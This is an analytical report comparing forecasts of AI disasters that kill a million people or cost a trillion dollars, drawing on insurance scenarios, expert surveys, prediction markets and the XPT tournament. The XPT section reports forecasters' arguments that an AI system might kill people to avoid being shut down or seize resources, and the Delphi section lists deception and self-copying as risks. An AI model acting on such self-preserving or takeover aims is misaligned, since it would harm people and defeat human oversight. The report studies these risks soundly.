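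The largest total for COVID-19 comes from pricing the deaths using the value of a statistical life, which Viscusi (2023) explains in *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card*. If 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and each would pay $900 to remove it, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. The value of a statistical life is then $9 million. Viscusi used $11.4 million for Americans and scaled the value for other countries in proportion to income. Applied to 6.6 million officially recorded deaths, this gives $29.4 trillion. Because the value rises with income, Americans account for 43 percent of the cost but only 17 percent of the deaths.

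Adjusting for the victims' ages would roughly halve the total, though Viscusi notes that the cost of illness could offset that reduction. The official death count is also too low, and Agarwal and colleagues cite estimates of 16 to 20 million.

Viscusi's figures work out to about $4.4 million per death, so a million deaths would be valued at $4.4 trillion. If lives count as damage, most disasters that meet the million-death threshold will also meet the trillion-dollar threshold. The exceptions would be disasters that mainly killed people in countries with average incomes below about an eleventh of the American level, where Viscusi's method values a life at less than $1 million.

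Some cost estimates include more than lost output. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Harvard economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put its cost to the United States at $16 trillion, about 90 percent of a year's output, as the Daily Maverick reported. According to the NZ Herald, $7.6 trillion of this was lost output and $2.6 trillion was continuing health costs for survivors. Most of the rest was the value of lives lost and of damage to mental health. *Economic burden of long COVID* (Bansal, 2025) reports an average estimate of $1 trillion a year worldwide, so long COVID alone may reach the threshold every year.

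### Financial crises, wars and natural disasters

The 2008 financial crisis may have done more lasting economic harm than COVID-19, though it destroyed almost no property. In slides, the IMF (2021) estimated the medium-term loss at around 8.5 percent of world output after the crisis and expected it to be 3 percent after the pandemic. World output after the crisis was a little over $70 trillion a year, so a loss of 8.5 percent was about $6 trillion in a single year.

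Wingender (2021) notes in *Slow-Healing Scars* that output fell about three times as much in the pandemic as in the financial crisis, and in half the time. Wingender still expected the pandemic to do less lasting damage, because governments had largely kept the financial system stable. A disaster that spreads to the banks can therefore cost more in the long run than one that doesn't, even if output falls less at first. None of these figures includes falls in share prices.

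Large wars can cost more than a trillion dollars in military spending alone. *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* (Congressional Research Service, 2010) estimates that the United States spent $4.1 trillion in 2011 dollars on the Second World War, $738 billion on the war in Vietnam, and about $1.1 trillion on Iraq, Afghanistan and related operations by 2010. These totals leave out destroyed cities, lost output and the later care of veterans.

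Estimates based on destroyed property are much lower. In February 2025 the World Bank and its partners estimated that the war in Ukraine had done $176 billion of direct damage, and that recovery would cost $524 billion over ten years.

The costliest natural disaster on most lists is the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan. The Japanese government put the damage at 16.9 trillion yen, about $210 billion at the time. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, cost about $200 billion in 2024 dollars. Either would have to be about five times as destructive to cost a trillion dollars. Earthquakes and storms do most of their damage in one region and leave most of the world economy running.

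### The Lloyd's and Cambridge scenarios

Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have modelled the cost of hypothetical disasters. Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost* describes a war involving two superpowers, and Lloyd's *The economic impact* describes a pandemic. Other scenarios include a solar storm and a run of extreme weather that causes food and water shortages. In each scenario, the cost is the world output lost over five years.

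Each scenario has three levels of severity, and the headline loss is the average of the losses at those levels, weighted by probability. Lloyd's also gives an expected loss, which is the headline loss multiplied by the chance that the scenario happens within five years. Dividing the expected loss by the headline loss gives that chance, which the last column of the table extends to the end of 2069, assuming constant risk.

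| Scenario | Average loss | Range | Expected loss | Chance in five years | Chance by end of 2069 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major conflict | $14.5 trillion | $7.8–50 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 10% | 58% |
| Pandemic | $13.6 trillion | $7.3–41.7 trillion | $396 billion | 2.9% | 22% |
| Food and water shock | $5 trillion | $3–17.6 trillion | $711 billion | 14% | 73% |
| Solar storm | $2.4 trillion | $1.2–9.1 trillion | $17 billion | 0.7% | 6% |

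Even the mildest version of each of the four risks costs more than $1 trillion. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one by the end of 2069 would be 92 percent. They are not fully independent, since a war could cause food shortages, but on these figures a trillion-dollar disaster is likely with or without AI. Lloyd's has also modelled a volcanic eruption, with an average loss of $1.6 trillion, and a global stagnation after the collapse of a key industry, which costs $5.2 trillion.

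In the conflict scenario, a superpower invades a major economy. Fighting wrecks infrastructure, sanctions cut trade and ships can no longer use important routes. The war ends within a year in the mildest version and lasts three years in the worst. Greater China loses the most, at $4.8 trillion. Lloyd's based the probability on how often wars of different sizes have occurred since 1947, but that period offers very little evidence about the highest of Lloyd's six levels, where this scenario belongs. Lloyd's probability is still fairly close to Samotsvety's forecast of a 12 percent chance per decade, or about 6 percent over five years, of a third world war that kills a million people within a year.

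Most of the loss in the pandemic scenario comes from lockdowns and travel restrictions. Lloyd's *Human pandemic* models the mildest version on SARS and MERS, the middle one on COVID-19, and the worst on a virus with no modern precedent that kills more than 5 percent of the people it infects. Lloyd's *Extreme space weather* bases its scenarios on the solar storm of 1989, the Carrington event of 1859 and a storm that missed Earth in 2012. Disruption lasts less than a week in the mildest case and several weeks in the worst.

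The losses for the milder events look too high. The real 1989 storm cost hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly in Quebec, while the scenario based on it costs $1.2 trillion. The economy has grown since then and relies far more on satellites, but that hardly explains a difference of more than a thousandfold. SARS killed fewer than 800 people, yet a similar outbreak costs $7.3 trillion in the model, more than half the IMF's figure for COVID-19.

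The Lloyd's probabilities, however, look too low for pandemics and solar storms. Madhav and colleagues estimate a 6.3 percent yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a million people. That comes to 28 percent over five years, almost ten times the Lloyd's figure. An earlier Lloyd's report, summarised in slides from Cambridge Judge Business School (2020), assumed a storm as strong as the Carrington event once every 150 years, which gives a 3.3 percent chance in five years and 25 percent by the end of 2069. Such a storm could leave 20 to 40 million Americans without power for between 16 days and two years. The scenarios are therefore better evidence that such events can cost trillions of dollars than of how often they will do so.

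### A trillion dollars as a share of world output

According to Lloyd's, the worst conflict it modelled would cost $50 trillion over five years, or 7.6 percent of world output in that period. This implies world output of about $130 trillion a year. A trillion dollars is 0.8 percent of that, or less than three days' production.

A trillion dollars will probably be a smaller share of yearly world output by the end of 2069 than it is today. If the world economy grows by 2 percent a year after inflation, output will reach about $305 trillion in today's dollars, and a trillion will be 0.33 percent of it. With 3 percent growth, output will reach about $460 trillion and the share will fall to 0.22 percent. If the trillion-dollar threshold is not adjusted for inflation, 2 percent growth and 2.5 percent inflation would reduce it to about ten hours of world output.

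Economic growth makes the trillion-dollar threshold easier to reach because there is more to lose in a larger economy. With 2 percent annual growth, a disaster in late 2069 would reach the threshold if it did as much harm, relative to the size of the economy, as a $430 billion disaster does now. With 3 percent growth, the equivalent is $280 billion. A repeat of the Japanese earthquake, scaled up in the same way, would reach a trillion dollars only if growth were at least about 3.7 percent a year.

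This assumes that losses grow in proportion to the economy. Richer countries can afford stronger buildings and spare power lines, which would slow the rise in losses. But if AI speeds up growth, as many of its developers expect, the trillion-dollar threshold will become a small share of output sooner.

### Why private insurers cannot cover it

According to Trout and colleagues, private insurers can cover catastrophes that cost up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain, and anything much larger is almost uninsurable without government help. A trillion dollars is at least thirty times that limit.

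Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million. An insurer that covers them all can expect about 100 claims a year, and the total will very rarely exceed $130 million. If a single shared fault instead causes every loss at once, the insurer owes $10 billion in an average of one year out of 100 and nothing in the others. The average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer needs nearly eighty times as much in reserve.

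AI is closer to the second case. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, so a defect in one model could affect thousands of insured firms at once. Trout and colleagues also report that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) comes from policies that neither mention AI nor charge for the risk. During COVID-19, similarly unclear wording led businesses and insurers to fight over whether policies covered the losses (Insurance Journal, 2024).

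Insurers usually respond to such risks by excluding them, as they did with terrorism in many policies after September 11. Airlines and builders that needed cover to operate or borrow had to stop work until governments stepped in. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if insurers, investors and customers all withdrew. That would be at least twenty times the direct loss, whereas the total cost of September 11 was less than three times the value of the property and lives lost. Their estimate draws on scenarios for cyberattacks, and the lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so it is better read as a possible worst case than as a forecast.

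US nuclear insurance is one model for sharing such losses. Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the nuclear industry jointly covers about $13 billion more, and the government is responsible for the rest. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes that AI developers form a similar pool, since standard policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. But a pool the size of the nuclear one would cover little more than 1 percent of a trillion-dollar loss. Governments would have to pay most of the remainder or leave it with the people and businesses that suffered the loss.

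## How likely do forecasters think a large AI disaster is?

AI experts think that by 2050 AI will probably cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. There are far fewer forecasts for disasters that kill a million people or cost a trillion dollars. Most of these forecasts give probabilities of about 10 to 45 percent, but they differ in their end dates and in which harms they count.

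### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same group of people about AI every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel has 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, though not all of them answer every survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at think tanks. It also includes answers from 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

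In the ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public.

Superforecasters don't usually give the highest figure. Their median in the nuclear survey by Williams and colleagues was a fifth of the experts', and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. But 50 deaths is not extreme, since a single airliner crash can kill more.

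Respondents most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

Assuming the event happens, both experts and superforecasters put the chance that it comes by 2031 at 25 percent and by 2035 at 50 percent. Multiplying these by the median chances that it happens at all gives the experts about 16 percent by 2031 and 31 percent by 2035, and the superforecasters 18 and 35 percent. These figures are approximate, because the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians. For the experts, they imply a risk of roughly 4 percent a year both before and after 2035, so at this level the experts don't seem to expect the risk to be concentrated in a short period.

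A much higher threshold in the same survey is a global catastrophe, to which experts gave a 2 percent chance by 2050 if AI is the cause, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The chance of a million deaths should lie somewhere between 2 and 62 percent. A rough estimate is possible if the chance falls by the same factor each time the death toll rises tenfold. From 50 deaths to 830 million is 7.2 tenfold steps, and the chance falls by a factor of 31, or about 1.6 per step. A million deaths is 4.3 steps above 50, which gives

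62% ÷ 1.6^4.3 ≈ 8% by 2050.

At constant risk, that would be about 14 percent by the end of 2069. The estimate is crude because the 62 percent includes disasters that cost $100 billion but kill nobody, and because the chance may not fall evenly with each tenfold step in size. Still, it shows how slowly the experts expect the odds to fall as disasters get larger. For wars between states, each tenfold step divides the chance by about 3.4.

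### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues asked about a threshold much closer to the one in the 2070 question. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The study included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds of questions between September and November 2025.

The survey divided the dangers of AI into 24 risks, and experts gave probabilities only for risks in their own fields. For "dangerous capabilities", such as deception, weapons design and an AI system's ability to copy itself, 120 experts claimed relevant knowledge. For "weapons and cyberattacks", which covers people deliberately using AI to cause harm, 84 did.

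For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The scale described each level for ten areas of harm, including the three below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference |
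| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1–100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion–$10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

An expert might give 5 points to negligible harm, 15 to minor, 35 to substantial, 25 to severe and 20 to catastrophic, which means a 20 percent probability of catastrophe. Each published figure is the average of these probabilities across all the experts who rated that risk.

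Assuming governments and companies carried on as before, the experts put the chance of catastrophe by late 2030 at an average of 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities (95 percent confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4 percent) and 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1 to 27.5 percent). The intervals show only how much the averages might have varied with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the averages might be from the truth. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, both averages fell to 12 percent.

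These figures are much higher than they would be for a million deaths alone, partly because intangible harms also count. An expert who expects AI to help create a total surveillance state can give points to the top level without expecting anyone to die. The results for other risks suggest that this happened often. Experts gave false information a 12.8 percent chance of catastrophe and power centralization an 18 percent chance. Neither seems that likely to kill a million people by 2030, but both could do great harm to democracy or privacy.

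The low financial threshold also raises the estimates. It is $100 billion, a tenth of the threshold in the 2070 question and about half the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Saeri and colleagues raised it from $10 billion after a pilot test because some risks already cost more than that every year. The question also asked about harm over five years, without limiting it to a single event. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, whether or not AI was involved, and five such years would cost more than $100 billion. An expert who added up losses in this way could give a high probability of catastrophe without expecting anything new to happen.

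The scale also has a gap, because a loss of $50 billion is too large for the fourth level and too small for the fifth. Experts who rounded up would have raised the estimated chance of catastrophe.

The figures may also be high partly because they are averages. If nine experts say 10 percent and one says 90 percent, the average is 18 percent but the median is 10 percent. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the likelihood of catastrophic outcomes, so a few very worried respondents may have raised the averages. LEAP reports medians, which are less sensitive to extreme answers.

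News coverage made the result sound more like a forecast of mass death. The summary in International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) mentioned a million deaths but not $100 billion. Its headline also presented the result as "one in five" scientists thinking AI could develop dangerous capabilities, although 21.5 percent is an average probability, not a share of respondents.

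Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise what experts believe, "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time. The experts specialise in AI risks and have no record of accurate forecasting. Some volunteered through a public form, so worried people may have been more likely to join. Each expert rated only the risks they worked on, which may be the ones that worry them most. Small changes to the scale could have moved some risks above or below 10 percent.

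Adding the risks together would not give the overall chance of catastrophe, because the risks overlap and one catastrophe may make others more likely. For example, a biological weapon designed with AI could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. At exactly 10 percent each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent only if those 18 risks were independent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability.

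They are less cautious when they discuss policy. They point out that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* repeats this as the study's first implication. The comparison makes sense only if the experts' percentages are close to the real risk.

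### Metaculus and Manifold

Forecasting websites offer estimates for many more combinations of size and date. Users of Metaculus submit probabilities rather than bets, and the site combines them into a community prediction. The two Metaculus questions in the table below cover only malfunctions, not misuse. "Rogue AI" in the table means that the harm was unexpected and did not result from human decisions.

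| Event | Deadline | Forecasters | Date of forecast | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths or $1 billion | End of 2030 | Manifold, 71 traders | October 2025 | 71% |
| 100 deaths or $1 billion, malfunction | End of 2031 | Metaculus | October 2025 | 80% |
| 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, malfunction | End of 2031 | Metaculus | October 2025 | 40% |
| 1,000 deaths | End of 2035 | Manifold, 3 traders | December 2025 | 70% |
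| 1 million deaths or $100 billion | End of 2029 | Manifold | Early 2025 | 32% |
| 1 million deaths or $1 trillion | End of 2069 | Manifold | Early 2025 | 44% |
| 1 million deaths, rogue AI | End of 2049 | Manifold, 8 traders | February 2026 | 36% |
| 10 million deaths | End of 2039 | Manifold, 9 traders | April 2025 | 18% |
| 5% of humanity within three months | End of 2029 | Manifold, 7 traders | March 2025 | 5% |

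The Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* covers events that cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage. Its community prediction rose from 25 percent in December 2024 to 40 percent by October 2025. The prediction for the smaller disaster was 80 percent in both early 2025 and October, so forecasters had become more worried about large malfunctions but not about malfunctions in general.

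Few of the forecasts are about a million deaths alone. In the best known of these, Samotsvety's forecasters estimated a 10 percent chance that AI would kill a million people within a single year by late 2034.

### Testing the forecasts for consistency

In early 2025, Manifold's prices implied a 56 percent chance of an AI disaster that killed at least 10,000 people before 2029, but a 55 percent chance of one that killed at least 1,000. These can't both be right, because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000.

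A trader could have profited from the prices in these two markets without any opinion about AI. The trader would buy one share for 55 units that pays 100 if a disaster kills at least 1,000 people, and another for 44 that pays 100 if no disaster kills at least 10,000. Only the second share pays if the worst disaster kills fewer than 1,000 people, only the first pays if it kills at least 10,000, and both pay if the toll falls in between. The trader would therefore spend 99 units and receive at least 100. But fewer than 15 people had bet on either market, and the guaranteed profit was one unit of play money after a wait of up to four years.

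The two prices were almost the same, which matters more than the one-point error. Taken literally, they implied no chance that the worst disaster would kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people. Traders had probably never compared the two markets.

The price of the 2070 question is also inconsistent with the prices in the rogue-AI market. In that market, the chance of a million deaths was 36 percent before 2050 and 47 percent before 2075, which implies about 45 percent before 2070. The 2070 question would count all of those disasters, as well as misuse, wars and trillion-dollar losses without deaths. Its price should therefore have been well above 45 percent, but it was 44 percent. The prices are about a year apart and only eight people had traded in the rogue-AI market, so the most likely explanation is that different people set them.

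Two markets from April 2025 are also hard to reconcile. Manifold's *Will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* had a price of 10 percent for the period before 2040. In the other market, the chance that an AI disaster would kill ten million people by the same date was 18 percent. The rogue-AI market excludes disasters whose operators knew of the risk and ignored it, but such disasters would have to account for at least eight of the 18 percentage points to explain the gap. A second Manifold market with the same title covered the period before 2045 and had a price of 24 percent. Three people had traded in each of the rogue-AI markets, so one large bet could have produced either price.

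Other surprising pairs of prices don't contradict each other. The 32 percent chance of a million deaths or $100 billion of damage before 2030 would grow to about 97 percent by 2070 if the annual risk stayed constant. The 2070 question was at only 44 percent, but its financial threshold is ten times higher, at $1 trillion. The two prices would be consistent if traders expected most of the disasters to cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion, or expected the risk to fall sharply after 2030.

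### Definitions and disagreement

Different definitions can explain much of the spread. Manifold's 70 percent for 1,000 deaths by 2035 is more than twice the chance that LEAP's experts gave to 50 deaths or $100 billion by the same year. But the Manifold market would count deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars that add up over the years, while LEAP asked about a single event. Samotsvety's 10 percent covers only deaths within a single year, and the 21.5 percent in the Delphi study includes financial and intangible harm, so a forecaster could accept both figures.

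Metaculus users gave a 40 percent chance that an AI malfunction would kill 1,000 people or cost $200 billion by the end of 2031. Any such malfunction would also meet LEAP's lower threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion, yet the LEAP medians imply only a 16 to 18 percent chance of reaching that threshold by about the same date, and no more than 35 percent even by 2035. Different definitions therefore can't explain the gap. The two groups must disagree about how dangerous AI will be in the next few years, unless opinion changed a great deal between October 2025 and June 2026.

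The gap is wider for the largest disasters. Manifold's traders gave a 5 percent chance that AI would kill more than 5 percent of humanity before 2030, while the LEAP experts gave a 0.3 percent chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2030. LEAP's definition of a catastrophe requires twice as many deaths, but that can hardly explain a seventeenfold difference. The Manifold market had only seven traders, which makes it weak evidence, so the LEAP figure deserves more weight.

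Forecasters who answer the same question also disagree. Samotsvety's AI forecasts ranged from 1 to 40 percent, and Metaculus gave a range of 8 to 60 percent around its prediction of 25 percent in December 2024. In LEAP's earlier surveys, roughly half of the total variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a single median shows.

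Agreement between separate forecasts may mean little. One of Samotsvety's forecasters cited the Metaculus prediction of 25 percent when estimating the risk from AI, so the two forecasts are not independent. Saeri and colleagues used the same Metaculus question to check their own results and described the two as broadly consistent within an order of magnitude. This test is easy to pass because any figure above about 2 percent is within a factor of ten of 21.5 percent. The Metaculus question also has a death threshold a thousand times lower than theirs.

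Asking the same forecasters about many disaster sizes and dates would remove some of these problems. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which several AI models answer such questions every week. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model searches for evidence and gives its own probabilities and reasons. The models don't get fatigued, so they can cover far more thresholds than a human panel, and their accuracy on other questions is now close to that of superforecasters.

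For the 2070 question, the market price is 44 percent, while the LEAP medians roughly imply a 14 percent chance of a million deaths. If both are right, about 30 of the 44 percentage points come from disasters that cost a trillion dollars but kill fewer than a million people. That is plausible if lost output counts as damage, since the 2008 financial crisis cost the world economy trillions of dollars in output without directly killing large numbers of people. The eight traders in the rogue-AI market would disagree, since they put the chance of a million deaths alone at about 45 percent.

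## Is AI a greater threat than nuclear war or pandemics?

Samotsvety's forecasters gave AI a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people by late 2034, compared with 23 percent for war and 22 percent for natural pandemics. AI ranks higher for larger disasters. Forecasters disagree about whether AI or nuclear war is more likely to cause a global catastrophe, but most of those who have compared the two think AI is more likely to cause human extinction. The ranking also depends on how fast they expect AI to advance.

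### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest forecasting tournament on these risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants made forecasts on their own, then joined teams, debated their reasons and revised their forecasts. Each team also wrote down the best arguments for high and low forecasts, and the organisers gave prizes for good arguments.

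The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward the most accurate forecasters, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict each other's forecasts and earn more for doing so accurately. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, notes that participants with high scores tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of AI experts put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, compared with 12 percent for all AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting each other, which may only show that they know each other well.

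The table gives median forecasts for the end of 2100. A dash means that the summaries of the tournament give no comparable figure.

| Cause | Global catastrophe: superforecasters | Global catastrophe: domain experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
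| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Natural causes other than disease | 0.05% | – | 0.0043% | – |
| Any cause | 9.05% | – | 1% | – |

The organisers collected the pathogen figures in a separate survey after the tournament, without discussion or written reasons, because they worried that debating the deadliest pathogens might produce dangerous ideas. According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, 73 superforecasters but only seven experts on biological risk answered the survey.

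Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2100. Domain experts' medians reverse that order, but they come from different groups, with 30 AI experts giving a median of 12 percent for AI and 13 nuclear experts giving 8 percent for nuclear weapons. People may choose a field because they already think its dangers are serious. There is no sign of this in the nuclear figure, since the Forecasting Research Institute reports that 45 experts from other fields also gave a median of 8 percent.

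The comparison also changes with the end date. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2030 (0.5 percent against 0.01 percent), but only 2.5 times as likely by 2050 (1.83 percent against 0.73 percent). AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35 percent, below the 1 percent nuclear experts gave for a nuclear catastrophe. The order reversed for the estimates by 2050, with 5 percent for AI and 3.4 percent for nuclear weapons.

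Participants made all these forecasts in 2022 and stopped updating them on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they had seen little of what language models could do. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion. Later events have not settled the disagreement, since the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

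### How often a catastrophe would end in extinction

For each cause, dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of a global catastrophe gives a rough idea of how often such a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. The superforecasters' medians for 2100 give about 18 percent for AI (0.38 ÷ 2.13), 2 percent for nuclear weapons (0.074 ÷ 4), 1 percent for engineered pathogens and 0.2 percent for natural ones. The experts' medians give 25 percent for AI, 7 percent for nuclear weapons, 33 percent for engineered pathogens and 1 percent for natural ones, though the pathogen figures come from seven people.

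These are ratios of medians, and the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. Suppose three forecasters put the chances of catastrophe and extinction at 1 and 0.5 percent, 2 and 0.01 percent, and 10 and 0.1 percent. The medians are 2 percent for catastrophe and 0.1 percent for extinction, a ratio of 5 percent. But the forecasters' own ratios are 50, 0.5 and 1 percent, with a median of 1 percent. Medians for separate causes also don't reliably add up to the median for all causes combined. The superforecasters' median extinction forecasts for the separate causes in the table add up to about 0.47 percent, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1 percent.

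Still, a ninefold difference between AI and nuclear weapons is large, and the forecasters gave reasons for it. A nuclear war would probably hit the Northern Hemisphere hardest, and few attackers would target the Arctic tundra or remote Pacific islands. To kill everyone, the war would have to cause a severe nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Some forecasters thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter. Others doubted that a global nuclear war would cause one, and suspected that some researchers had exaggerated the danger because they were campaigning for arms control.

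Nuclear experts gave twice the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe but seven times their figure for extinction. Disagreement about how severe a nuclear winter would be may explain the difference. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups disagreed more about this than about how likely a nuclear war is.

AI differs from nuclear war and pandemics because the danger might continue after the first attack. Some XPT forecasters argued that an AI system could have a lasting reason to remove people, for example to stop them from shutting it down. It might also take resources that people need to survive, or change the climate to suit its own purposes. Sceptics replied that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that people would defend themselves, and that an AI system would gain little from hunting down isolated communities. They added that looking for resources in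 space might be easier.

Open Philanthropy, which funds work on catastrophic risks, published an earlier statement that likewise described extinction as much less likely than a smaller catastrophe for every risk, "with the possible exception of advanced artificial intelligence".

Superforecasters thought AI was less likely than nuclear weapons to cause a global catastrophe, but they wanted to spend more on it. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 extra researchers among the risks. Nuclear risk came first only when superforecasters divided $50 billion in an imaginary world with no existing spending, and only in the survey after the tournament. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded compared with other risks.

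### Are the pandemic forecasts too low?

By Samotsvety's figures, natural pandemics are more likely than AI to kill a million people, but the superforecasters and experts in the XPT both considered them less likely than AI to cause a global catastrophe. The comparison depends on how quickly the odds fall as pandemics get larger. XPT participants also forecast the chance that a pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity, now about 83 million people, within five years. The superforecasters' median was 3.63 percent for natural pathogens and 4 percent for engineered ones, while the experts' medians were 8.14 and 10.25 percent.

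Most teams started from history, usually with a rate of about 0.3 to 0.35 percent a year for natural pathogens. Williams reports that this implied a 20 to 24 percent chance by 2100. The median superforecaster's estimate was about a sixth of that, and in their written reasons forecasters most often mentioned modern medicine. One team added that many of the worst epidemics had struck people with no immunity, as smallpox did in the Americas. Because travel now connects most of the world, a comparable disaster would probably need a new pathogen.

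Madhav and colleagues' simulations imply a much higher risk. They estimate a 0.6 percent chance each year of a respiratory pandemic that kills at least 100 million people, or about 1.2 percent of humanity. If that annual risk stayed constant, the chance of such a pandemic by the end of 2100 would be 36 percent, ten times the superforecasters' figure for one that kills more than 1 percent of humanity. The superforecasters thought a pandemic that kills more than 10 percent was about 28 percent as likely as one that kills more than 1 percent. If the simulations were right and that ratio held, natural pandemics would have about a 10 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100, which would put them above both AI and nuclear weapons in the superforecasters' list.

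The model may overestimate how deadly typical outbreaks are, and COVID-19 killed only about 0.3 percent of humanity even by the higher estimates. But the model's disagreement with the superforecasters is too large to ignore. AI's ranking above natural pandemics depends partly on the superforecasters being right about how much modern medicine has reduced the danger.

### Slow and rapid AI progress

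In the 2026 LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how the risk would differ between slow and rapid AI progress. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best people at intellectual and physical tasks.

If AI progress is slow, the median expert gives AI a 0.08 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures for the same years are 1, 5 and 10 percent. Without either assumption, the experts' median for 2050 is 2 percent, which is closer to the slow-progress estimate of 1 percent.

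Respondents with high and low forecasts agreed that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen after the first serious accidents. Some expected those accidents to lead to protective laws before any AI disaster could kill a tenth of humanity.

The survey also covered catastrophes from any cause. To avoid the problem with ratios of medians, the institute divided each expert's forecast for AI by their forecast for all causes, then took the median of those shares. AI's median share of global catastrophic risk by 2100 was about 30 percent with slow progress and 67 percent with rapid progress.

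If respondents counted each catastrophe under only one cause, an AI share of 67 percent would put AI ahead of nuclear war and pandemics combined. A share of 30 percent is harder to interpret, because AI could be the largest or second-largest cause. In the superforecasters' median XPT forecasts for 2100, AI accounted for about 24 percent of total catastrophic risk and nuclear weapons for about 44 percent.

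XPT participants also thought the risk depended heavily on whether more capable AI arrived. In the survey after the tournament, they estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI existed by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that changes the economy just as profoundly. On that condition, the median estimate for extinction from AI rose from 0.225 to 1 percent among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2 to 6 percent among the AI experts. One percent is more than 13 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction from nuclear weapons.

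### Estimates for 2070

Neither study has a forecast for 2070, but both have forecasts for 2050 and 2100. One way to fill the gap is to assume that the yearly risk is constant between those two dates. The period from the end of 2050 to the end of 2069 is 19 of the 50 years. If P₂₀₅₀ and P₂₁₀₀ are the chances of a disaster by the end of those years, the chance by the end of 2069 is

1 − (1 − P₂₀₅₀) × [(1 − P₂₁₀₀) ÷ (1 − P₂₀₅₀)]^(19/50).

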